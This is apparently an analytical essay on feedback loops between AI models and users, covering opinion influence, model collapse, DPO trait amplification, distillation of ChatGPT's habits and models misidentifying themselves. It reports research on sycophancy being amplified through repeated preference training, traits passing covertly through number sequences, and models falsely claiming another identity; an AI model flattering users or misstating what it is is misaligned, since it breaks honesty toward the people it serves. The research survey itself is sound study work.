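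Glickman and Sharot also found out why the network exaggerated. When they trained it on correct answers, with just enough switched to make 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it answered "more sad" every time. If nothing in a picture helps to predict the answer, the more common answer is always the best guess. Value questions may be more like the random case, because people who make the same request can want different things, and the request may not show which. But a language model doesn't have to give its best guess every time, so it need not exaggerate as much as this network did.

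A separate task with moving dots shows that an algorithm's influence can build up. Participants estimated what percentage of dots moved to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by about 25 points. After 30 trials, their own bias had risen by about 2 points. In a follow-up where another 50 people worked only with this algorithm, the average increase was 5 points and was still growing from block to block. An accurate algorithm made people's independent judgements more accurate. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

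The task closest to a social attitude used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When the researchers asked it for a photograph of a financial manager, 85% of its images showed white men. People who saw these images became more likely to pick a white man from six faces as the probable financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. The task measured a belief about who does a certain job, which is different from a view about how people ought to treat each other.

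This evidence covers only one pass through the loop, with new people at each stage. Nobody trained a second network on data from the people the first had influenced. In June 2026, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno described the closed loop, in which people's increasingly similar output becomes training data for the systems that made it similar, as still unstudied.

### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues ran a loop for many rounds, with models in place of the people. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play both 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person held a short written opinion on one topic, such as whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg betrayed her ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read opinions from the group and stated its own, and the simulated people revised theirs.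 Another model then placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme statements.

On all four topics, the opinions gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg simulation, they began in two opposing clusters, averaging close to 0.5, and ended close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same kind of convergence in eight runs with various topics and starting opinions.

Showing that a topic had several possible outcomes would require some runs on that topic to end near 0.1 and others near 0.9 from the same starting opinions. No such case is reported. Differences between topics are not evidence of this, because the choice of which extreme statement counts as 0 is arbitrary and the model may favour one side of each question. Such a preference would be an independent pull, h, which could take every run on a topic to the same outcome.

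There are some signs of such a pull. In a published excerpt from the Ginsburg simulation, the first four of the authority's five replies end by defending Ginsburg's decision or calling it a balance of considerations. Two of these replies went to simulated people who had called the decision selfish or a matter of pride. In another version of the simulation, agents' numerical beliefs about whether Barack Obama was a good president averaged 0.5 at first and ended up at 0.89. Chance might have caused this rise, or the model might simply have been biased in Obama's favor.

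The instructions probably contributed as well. They required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. Some groups still drifted towards hedged opinions, which suggests that the model's tendency to hedge was strong. The authority had to choose one of the existing opinions. If 100 people keep copying one another's opinions, they will eventually all hold the same one, even if nobody favours a particular view, just as a record of fixed size ends up with balls of one colour.

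An earlier design, which Qiu and colleagues abandoned, is more informative about path dependence. Simulated users asked an AI tutor about items in a shared list of 100 statements, added what they had learned and moved items up or down in importance. The list initially covered a wide mix of topics, including lying, capital punishment and animal rights. In one run, statements about research integrity had taken over the whole list by round 700. In another, statements about the thalamus, a part of the brain, took over from round 1,900, while in a third no topic took over.

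These runs ended differently, so chance events along the way affected the outcome. But the researchers had cut the list back to 100 items after every round, and when they removed this limit, the takeover no longer occurred. They concluded that the limit was the main cause and dropped the design, because they wanted to study the feedback between people and AI. The result still suggests a risk for training sets that discard old material, although it concerns the number of surviving topics, not the balance of opinion on any one of them.

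### What people typed into ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues studied real users through WildChat, a record of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They then examined whether the ideas in users' messages became less varied over time, and whether this sped up when OpenAI replaced one version of a model with the next.

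They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change" or "public health services", and arranged them in a tree, where related concepts share a branch. To measure diversity, they considered pairs of concepts drawn at random from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in that branch, their measure is

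D = 1 − log(average of T/B)/log T.

Suppose a tree contains a million concepts, and two random concepts typically share a branch of a thousand. T/B is then 1,000, and D = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. D would be close to 1 if most pairs shared only the tree itself, and 0 if all the concepts were identical. The main analysis covered only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

Over the year, this diversity fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues leave open why the trends differed, but they doubt that people moving some kinds of work from one model to the other would explain such a difference in value-laden concepts.

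To test whether new versions affected diversity, they fitted one curve to the period before each version change and another to the period after it, then compared the slopes where the curves met. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, would change the slope smoothly, so a sudden bend on the day of the change suggests that the new version caused it. The trend bent downwards at all three changes for which they had data. With other measures of diversity, the result mostly held for two of the changes but was ambiguous for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update.

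A second analysis tested whether messages from each of the most active 1% of users became less varied after more version changes, adjusting for time, language and other differences. The effect on the main measure was negative with p = .07, meaning a result at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time if version changes had no effect. The effect was negative on all six measures tested, but statistically significant on only two.

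Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that randomised experiments should come next. They are not certain why the drops occurred, and they acknowledge that anything else that changed at the same moment could have affected the results. Their description of it as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs therefore seems too strong. A new version may behave differently for many reasons, and people may write differently to it as a result. The bend would then show that models influence users, but it would look the same whether or not the new version had learned from their earlier conversations.

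The measure also captures little about which side people took. Messages for and against capital punishment both contribute the concept "capital punishment", so D could stay the same even if users went from an even split to 95% on one side while discussing the same subjects. The study is therefore evidence about what people discuss with ChatGPT, and only indirect evidence about z.

### Where the evidence is thinnest

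The evidence for the feedback loop is weakest on how people influence later models. Randomised experiments with several thousand people have tested how models influence people, and the main doubts are about how long the effects last and how much a model's ordinary default matters. Models learn from data, and people hand over model-written text with few changes, but we have no measurement of how much one model's default changes the next model's through its users.

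Suppose people became 0.25 points franker for each point of frankness in the model, which is the rough figure from the writing experiment. Without people's influence on each other, the loop through the model could exceed a slope of 1 only if the next model moved by more than 4 points for each point in people's feedback. Glickman and Sharot's network moved by about 5, but on noisy judgements of faces. A company's mixture of old web text, new ratings and written principles might move its model by far less than 1.

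A company could test this by giving two random groups of users models with different defaults for several months, then training a separate model on each group's later messages and ratings. If the original models' defaults differed by 20 points and the new models' by 5, the slope for that round would be 0.25. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run randomised trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. This would measure the effect on people, but only a developer can train the chatbot's next version on their changed messages.

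## Does training on model-written text narrow the values a model represents?

A model's answers can reach the next model without changing anyone's mind, because people post them on web pages and developers put them into training sets. Training successive models on data that earlier models partly wrote is called recursive training. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that this can make models progressively worse, an effect they named model collapse. The models gradually stop reflecting the original data, beginning with whatever was rare in it. Minority views on value questions are rare almost by definition, so they might be among the first to disappear.

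### When each model learns only from the last

Suppose 30% of feedback opens with criticism, 68% opens with reassurance, and 2% opens by asking the writer what kind of response they want. A model learns these shares exactly and writes 100 new pieces of feedback. Developers then train the next model only on those 100 pieces.

The probability that none of the 100 opens with the question is 0.98^100, or about 13%. If that happens, the next model's training data contains no examples of the habit, and no later model in the chain can recover it. If the habit survives, there is a similar risk of losing it in the next generation. The chance that it disappears within five generations is slightly above 50%.

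Either of the two common styles can also disappear, but this takes longer. We can measure diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen pieces open in different ways. If each generation learns from n pieces, this probability is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n per generation. With n = 100, half of the diversity is lost on average after 69 generations, and eventually only one style remains. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the equivalent end point in a language model, when the model produces a single token (a word or part of a word) whatever it originally learned.

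These numbers depend heavily on the sample size. With a million texts per generation, halving the diversity would take about 690,000 generations, and a view expressed in 2% of texts would be very unlikely to vanish in one generation. Only a view expressed in about one text in a million would have a substantial chance (37%) of doing so.

Besides chance in sampling, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two other sources of error that build up over the generations: a model may be too limited to represent its data, and training may not find the best version of the model. More data won't necessarily fix either. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats recursive training as a random walk, adds that collapse comes sooner if the errors lean in one direction.

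The same paper examines how quickly the training set must grow to prevent collapse. In the feedback example, if the sample starts at 100 and doubles every generation, about 98% of the original diversity is never lost. If it grows by only 100 each generation, diversity still falls towards zero, but 93% is left after a thousand generations.

### When the old text stays

Developers don't usually throw away everything written before the last model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared chains of models in which new output replaced the old data with chains in which it was added to them. They used small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, and a collection of very simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models.)

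When model-written text replaced the earlier training data, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and their output gradually became nonsense. When it was added to the earlier data, the error stayed level or fell. The accumulated training sets were also larger, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers repeated the replacement test with equally large sets of purely model-written text. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

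Their mathematical explanation uses a simpler model, in which each generation estimates a straight-line relationship from data. When new data replaces the old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data is added to the old, the error added in generation i is proportional to 1/i², because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded.

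The feedback example behaves the same way. Suppose the record starts with 100 human-written pieces, and each model adds 100 more, reproducing the shares it learned. If no fresh human text arrives, this is Pólya's urn with balls added in batches. On average, diversity falls by only about 0.6% in total, however long the process runs. The two original pieces that open with a question stay in the record, so even if one model writes no pieces with that kind of opening, a later one can.

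Where the shares settle still depends on chance. A frank share that starts at 30% typically ends about 4 percentage points higher or lower. If the record starts with a million human-written pieces and grows by a million at a time, the typical difference is 0.04 points. So with plenty of old text and models that copy faithfully, recursive training would hardly change the balance of values.

Researchers disagree about how reassuring this is. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that accumulation is more realistic because training sets have been growing. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third. They also consider their setup pessimistic, since it adds model-written text without filtering it. But *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes later work that found collapse even in mixtures of real and model-written data, and an argument that accumulation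 only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model at the end of an accumulating chain is still worse than one trained only on real data.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only unlimited growth in error, whereas others would also count a lasting loss of quality. Whether old data are kept may also depend on the kind of data. Old web pages stay available, but a company may well discard ratings of a model it no longer offers.

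A bigger problem for values is that average error barely reflects minority views. Suppose a model gives the question-first opening 1% of the time instead of the correct 2%. Its average error in predicting the opening, measured in the usual way, rises by about 0.004, on a scale where guessing between two equally likely answers scores 0.69. A researcher watching the average could easily miss that the model gives the minority opening half as often as it should.

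Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar with pictures of faces. When data accumulated, the generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

### When models exaggerate the majority

Both calculations assumed that a model reproduces the shares in its training data. Models may instead overrepresent whatever is most common, as Liu and colleagues found for survey answers. If a share z of the data is frank, the odds of frankness in the data are z/(1 − z). A simple way to represent the effect is to raise these odds to a power a, so that the model's odds are [z/(1 − z)]^a. With a = 1, the model reproduces the shares in its data exactly. With a = 1.25, data that are 30% frank produce a model that is 26% frank.

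One generation of this makes little difference, but the effect compounds. If 45% of the original data is frank and each later model trains only on the previous model's output, 13% of the tenth model's output is frank.

New human text counteracts this narrowing. Suppose a fraction f of each generation's data is new human writing, evenly divided between frankness and reassurance, and the rest comes from the previous model. Near an even split, one extra point of frankness in the old data produces (1 − f)a extra points in the new data, where a is the number it would produce without any new human writing. If (1 − f)a is greater than 1, an even split is unstable and there are two attractors. With a = 1.25, that happens when f is below 20%.

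| Fresh human text (f) | Attractors for the frank share, with a = 1.25 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 19% | 37% and 63% |
| 10% | 12% and 88% |
| 0% | 0% and 100% |

This is a toy calculation, and nobody has measured *a* for a commercial model's values. The threshold is also very sensitive to *a*. Glickman and Sharot's network, which turned a 53% lean into 65%, had an *a* of about 5. At that value, there would be two attractors unless about 80% of the data were fresh.

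There can be two attractors even when the human text is not evenly divided. If people who write without a model are frank 60% of the time and supply 10% of the data, the attractors are at about 16% and 92% frank, with the boundary at 42%. A loop that started below 42% would then settle at about 16%, producing mostly reassurance, although most of the people contributing to it preferred frankness.

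Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, prove a more general version of this result for models with any number of possible outputs. They study temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature T raises the odds between any two outputs to the power 1/T, so a = 1.25 corresponds to T = 0.8.

They find that at T = 1, the model drifts a limited distance from its original data, and drifts less if it started with more data, provided that its training errors have no systematic direction. Below 1, if the model learns accurately, one output almost always ends up dominating. Above 1, some outputs disappear and the rest become equally common. So a high temperature wouldn't preserve a society's values either, since it would turn a 30% minority into half.

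In their theorems the data accumulate, so keeping the old text doesn't prevent this kind of narrowing, though it slows the narrowing greatly. With a = 1.25, no fresh text and a frank share slightly below half, the share's distance from an even split doubles in about three generations if new text replaces the old. If the text accumulates, that distance doubles only after the whole record has grown about 16-fold.

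This may be partly why Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who trained only a handful of generations, found that accumulation prevented any rise in error even at a temperature of 0.3. But temperature in a language model acts on one token at a time, and nobody knows how much a given temperature would exaggerate opinions.

Marchi and colleagues say that their results still hold when each round includes a limited amount of outside data, but that enough of it could prevent the degeneration. They don't give a general figure for how much is enough. In the toy calculation with two evenly matched answers, the amount needed is 1 − 1/a.

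### How much human text is left

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the best current estimate of f for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

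Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) gives a much lower figure, based on 490,000 English-language pages. It found strong signs of AI authorship in around 10% of pages sampled for July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026). A likely reason for the gap is that Pew reported the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues corrected for their detectors' errors. Pew's restriction to English can't explain it, because Visokay and colleagues found more model-written text in English than in other languages.

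Both figures describe the whole web, including pages from long before ChatGPT. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) classified roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

So perhaps two thirds of new web pages are still free of model-written text. If f is two thirds, the toy model has two attractors only if a is above about 3. At the recent rate of growth, model-written text would be on 80% of all pages by about 2033, though there is no strong reason to expect that rate to last that long. Pages that a model has only edited also count as containing model-written text, so the share of words that models chose is presumably lower than the share of pages.

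Dolezal and colleagues also found evidence that more model-written text is associated with less variety in meaning and more positive sentiment, but no significant evidence that it is associated with less factual accuracy or less variety in style. A more positive web would presumably affect what the next model learns about reassurance, although cheerful wording is not the same as a preference for comforting people.

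Besides training on web pages, developers fine-tune models on example answers generated by existing models. The share of model-written text could be far higher in fine-tuning data than on the web, and *Value Drifts* reports that fine-tuning does the most to set a model's values.

The companies with the most capable models publish little about how they filter model-written text. Such text is difficult to detect, especially outside English. Binoculars, one of the detectors that Visokay and colleagues tested, caught only 15% of the model-written text in languages other than English. Choosing well-connected sites would reduce the share of model-written text in training data. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them, and estimated that 11.6% of pages in the top group contained model-written text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. But the bottom group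 consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, so a developer who left it out would also lose the writing of many ordinary people.

Developers can also keep text from before 2022 or pay people to write new text, though Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that the new text may still reflect models' influence on its writers. The older text avoids this problem, but it can't contain people's views on questions that arose later.

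### What happens to opinions over the generations

Most experiments on recursive training measure prediction error, text quality or variety of wording, and few measure opinions. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) measured opinions in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using chains of 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh small model (one to two billion parameters) on 4,000 posts drawn from the pool accumulated so far, then added a mix of the model's own posts and new human ones to the pool.

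On a collection of ordinary tweets, variety and quality barely changed when one sixteenth of the added posts were model-written. Both fell when the proportion was an eighth, and fell further at a quarter, but the losses did not grow beyond a half. Other collections, including one of Reddit posts, were less affected.

For politics, they made five datasets of tweets by US senators, with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tweets coming from the left-wing part of the collection. A larger model then rated the political lean of what each chain produced. In general, strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of moderately partisan ones stayed about the same.

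A strong average lean in either direction weakened, a moderate left lean strengthened, and a moderate right lean became a left lean. A single pull towards a point somewhat left of neutral would produce all of these results. If that is the explanation, the chains had one attractor, perhaps because their starting models already leaned left, and the original balance of opinion would matter less and less. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and they compared only five mixtures.

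In the tweets, both sides lost their strongest statements, which is a different kind of narrowing from the toy calculation, where the majority side wins. If the same happened with feedback, harsh criticism and lavish praise could both become milder while the frank share stayed at 30%. A survey that measured only z wouldn't detect this change.

Kovač and colleagues also trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia text together, and found that the properties of one source rarely affected what happened to text from another. Only 3 of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed between sources. Values might therefore narrow in some settings and not in others. For example, a model's advice on short stories could become uniformly gentle while its comments on code remained blunt.

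*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) also suggests a single equilibrium. It tracked gender bias over three generations of data from one small Google model, each generated from the previous generation's output. The bias approached the same level regardless of where it started. However, the study covered only three generations, and the model itself stayed the same throughout.

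The broadest test so far is by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, cynicism about human nature and a superstitious optimism. Each new model then started from the same original model and was trained on its predecessor's output. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points from the fourth round onwards.

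Traits mostly stayed the same or faded. When the models learned from free-form documents, which resemble web text, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. With enough data, traits could persist for at least 20 rounds without growing. Many of the exceptions were fragile. With 24 initial examples, the superstitious optimism grew in some runs, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth round. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten repeats that began from the same first model, and in none when the researchers trained the first model afresh. Models whose traits were amplified also tended to become incoherent, and the very optimistic one eventually wrote mostly lucky emojis.

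These results count against the idea that imitation alone makes a value grow stronger with each round of training. Political bias did grow in an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which Roe and colleagues mention, when GPT-2 was trained repeatedly on its own articles, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, but used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait.

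A trait can matter for path dependence even if it only persists from one model to the next. If a model that is 40% frank produces a successor that is 40% frank, and a 60% frank model produces a 60% frank one, then any starting level will persist until something else changes it, as in Pólya's plain urn.

### Ratings that build on each other

Roe and colleagues found reliable amplification in only one setting. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to produce more answers like the preferred one and fewer like the rejected one. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, which imitates users who always prefer the newest version. When each round continued from the previous model, traits often grew until they reached an extreme, and the text stayed fairly coherent, although the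 sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the growth almost disappeared.

The formula behind DPO helps to explain this, and also shows how ratings can narrow a range of opinions. Suppose that a model is frank half the time and 60% of raters prefer the frank answer, so that the odds among raters are 1.5 to 1. If training runs to completion, the model's new odds of frankness are

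old odds × 1.5^(1/β),

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 1, the new odds are also 1.5, so the model is frank 60% of the time and matches its raters. With β = 0.1, one of the values that Roe and colleagues used, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model is frank 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who prefer reassurance almost never get it.

Repeated training can have the same effect even at β = 1. If the second round starts from the first round's model and the raters still divide 60 to 40, it multiplies the odds of a frank answer by 1.5 again. After ten rounds the model is frank 98% of the time, although the raters' preferences have not changed. If every round restarts from the original model, the resulting model is frank 60% of the time, however many rounds there are.

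In practice, developers stop training well before completion, and the two answers in a pair often express similar values, so actual models should narrow less than this. However, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite Slocum and colleagues (2025) for the concern that this stage of training compresses varied preferences into a narrower range of responses. No published experiment seems to have tracked the whole range of a model's opinions through several rounds of training on real users' ratings.

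Roe and colleagues didn't use real ratings either. They did not try DPO on sycophancy, but they say it could easily grow this way because users may keep rewarding agreement. They recommend limiting how many rounds of DPO build on one another. Restarting from an earlier model would stop a steady 60% preference from compounding, but it would not help if users' preferences had moved to 70% in the meantime.

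## How far did early ChatGPT's habits spread into other models?

Roe and colleagues passed chosen traits from model to model in a laboratory. Traits have also spread between models outside the laboratory, though developers mostly did not choose them. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within four months other developers had trained models on its answers. ChatGPT's habits are the best place to look for evidence that an accident in one company's training could set the defaults of a whole industry.

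### Forty raters and their instructions

OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same methods as InstructGPT, a sibling model that it documented in more detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts, over 96% of them in English. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained InstructGPT to give answers that the reward model scored highly. A ranking of nine answers counted as 36 comparisons, so one contractor's taste could shape many of the comparisons the reward model learned from.

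With only 40 contractors, chance could have had some influence on which preference was in the majority. If 60% of the people OpenAI might have hired preferred frank criticism to reassurance, a random group of 40 would still have had about a 7% chance of containing a majority who preferred reassurance. But the group was not random, because candidates had to pass a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's own researchers. Among the 19 contractors who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups, followed by Americans.

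Recruitment and instructions probably mattered more than which 40 people happened to apply. A second group of OpenAI contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This is only weak evidence about values, because the second group came from the same agencies and GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all. The two groups could have agreed that InstructGPT was better but still disagreed about, for example, how to criticise a short story.

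OpenAI told its raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and to put helpfulness first when labelling training data. In borderline cases, they were to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This question probably favours reassurance, since few people expect customer service to criticise their writing. InstructGPT also gave long, hedging answers to some simple questions. OpenAI's researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knew.

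Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

To train ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations in which its trainers played both the user and the assistant. The trainers could see a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies, so a model may already have written some of the text from which ChatGPT learned to converse. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed this to trainers preferring longer answers that looked more thorough, and to over-optimisation, in which training pushes too hard towards whatever the reward model scores highly. ChatGPT also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant, although OpenAI would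 have preferred it to ask for clarification.

So ChatGPT's best-known catchphrase was a side effect, and OpenAI had listed it as a fault by the time the public first saw it.

The timing was partly chance. ChatGPT was free and had few rivals, and by some estimates it reached 100 million users in January 2023, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Ouyang and colleagues mention two concurrent projects that also trained assistants on human feedback, one by Askell and colleagues and one by Bai and colleagues. If one of those assistants had reached the public first, people would have filled the web with different verbal tics. But the broad aim might have been much the same, because OpenAI took the wording "helpful, honest, and harmless" from Askell and colleagues. Amanda Askell had worked on InstructGPT before she moved to Anthropic.

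### A cent an answer

A developer can distil a model using only its answers, without its parameters or training data. The developer collects prompts, then either sends them to the original model (the teacher) and records its replies, or finds teacher replies that other people have posted. After discarding the unusable replies, the developer fine-tunes another model (the student) to predict the rest word by word.

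We can work out what this does to a default. Suppose a share z of the teacher's replies to writers open with criticism, and the student gives this opening a probability p. The student's average error on the opening is

−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = z. If the teacher is frank 20% of the time, a student that is frank half the time has an error of 0.69, and one that is frank 20% of the time has an error of 0.50. Training therefore moves the student towards 20%. The formula is the same for a considered policy, a legal disclaimer and a verbal tic.

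*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released by a group at Stanford University on 13 March 2023, showed how cheaply one model could be trained on another's answers. The group started with 175 instructions and human-written answers, then had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the same GPT-3.5 family as ChatGPT, produce 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest version of LLaMA, Meta's new language model, on this set took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competitors, which was one reason the group limited Alpaca to academic research.

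A second copy followed on 30 March. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a team from several universities trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA for about $300 on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The team did not have to generate the answers because the posted chats already included them.

Alpaca and Vicuna make a rough natural experiment, because both began as LLaMA models but were trained on the outputs of different OpenAI models, Alpaca on text-davinci-003's and Vicuna on ChatGPT's. Alpaca's answers, like text-davinci-003's, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. Vicuna's were more detailed and better structured than Alpaca's. The difference in style probably came from the OpenAI models, although Vicuna's developers had also changed the training method to handle longer conversations.

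In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured what such copies did and did not learn. They too gathered existing ChatGPT answers instead of querying the model themselves. ShareGPT gave them about 50,000 conversations after they removed duplicates and non-English text. They added 27,000 answers from HC3, a research collection that sets ChatGPT's answers beside people's, and 10,000 from Discord chat servers. So much material was available because ChatGPT was so popular. This is a simple case of increasing returns, in which the model became easier to copy as more people used it.

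In blind comparisons, crowd workers judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving showed no improvement over the original LLaMA. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT and the copy both answered a technical question about machine learning with an overview, then a list, then a summary, but ChatGPT's list was mostly right and the copy's was entirely wrong.

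The raters' scores soon stopped rising as the researchers added more transcripts, which suggests that the models needed relatively few examples to learn ChatGPT's manner. Narrow skills were also easy to copy. About 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of factual question brought a copy close to ChatGPT's accuracy on them. The way a model opens its feedback is also a narrow habit, so it should be easy to copy too. These models were small and weak by the standards of 2026, and the conclusion about ability may not hold for stronger models trained the same way, but there is no obvious reason why stronger models would be worse at picking up manners.

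OpenAI's models could also influence other models by scoring them, without supplying any text. LMSYS used GPT-4 to compare Vicuna with its rivals, and GPT-4 rated Vicuna above Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model GPT-4 scores highest is partly adopting GPT-4's standards.

### What the copies picked up

Models trained on ChatGPT's output reproduced the length and structure of its answers, and they sometimes misidentified themselves. LMSYS warned that Vicuna might not identify itself accurately, as one would expect of a model trained on 70,000 conversations in which the assistant was ChatGPT.

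Refusals and disclaimers presumably spread in the same way, because a student model is trained to predict them like any other reply. If ChatGPT declined to discuss a subject, a student trained on the transcripts would tend to decline too, even if its developer had no view on the subject. A developer can prevent this by deleting the refusals before training, so what a student learns depends on the filtering as well as on the teacher. LMSYS, for example, removed some inappropriate and low-quality samples. ShareGPT users had already selected which chats to post, and people are more likely to post a chat that impressed or amused them than a routine one.

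The evidence on political lean is newer and is not specific to ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues' student models picked up their teachers' leanings from material that contained no explicit opinion questions. A student model could also learn the habit of giving hedged, balanced answers to political questions, but Alpaca's and Vicuna's developers tested their models for quality and did not check their opinions.

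Such material still has some meaning in it, but subliminal learning does not need any. Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference for cats by training on number sequences the teacher generated. If this were common, no amount of filtering would make training data safe. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, under varying conditions. Each student trained on 10,000 of the teacher's number sequences.

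Before the training, 8.9% of the answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, up to 97.9% did, depending on the training method and the standing instruction at the start of the conversation. The effect appeared when Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained the whole model. As the add-on got larger, the effect grew and then shrank. The share reached 97.9% when the instruction told the model, in both training and testing, that it was ChatGPT. With Qwen's usual instruction, which gives its real name and maker, the peak was 50.4%. When the researchers trained the model with the usual instruction but tested it without any, at most 13.1% of its answers mentioned wolves. When they switched off the add-on only where the model was processing the word "Qwen", the effect vanished or became much weaker.

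Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning fragile, and their evidence is persuasive for open models. They could not examine OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of ChatGPT's early influence, because it works best between closely related models, and Alpaca and Vicuna were derived from Meta's models rather than OpenAI's. Their inherited habits came from text that anyone could read and, with some effort, filter. Subliminal learning seems more plausible within a single company, where a model may be trained on the output of a closely related one.

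### Models that give the wrong name

Developers rarely announce that they have trained on a competitor's answers, so researchers look for traces. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) measures how closely a model's answers resemble a reference model's and how often adversarial prompts get it to claim a false identity. The second measure can miss copying. Phi-4's developers designed it to learn from GPT models, yet it did not have the highest false-identity score, and the paper infers that they had cleaned up the data about identity. The measure can also suggest copying that didn't happen, because models can make up an answer about who they are.

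Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, tested whether 16 more recent models would misidentify themselves. They hid questions about the model's name, maker and country inside stories, unrelated tasks and pictures, using up to twelve prompts and running each one ten times. Models directly claimed a false identity in 0 to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. The wrongly named companies were mostly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

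| Model | Conversations with a direct false claim |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, its successor | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6, its successor | 11% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | near 0% |

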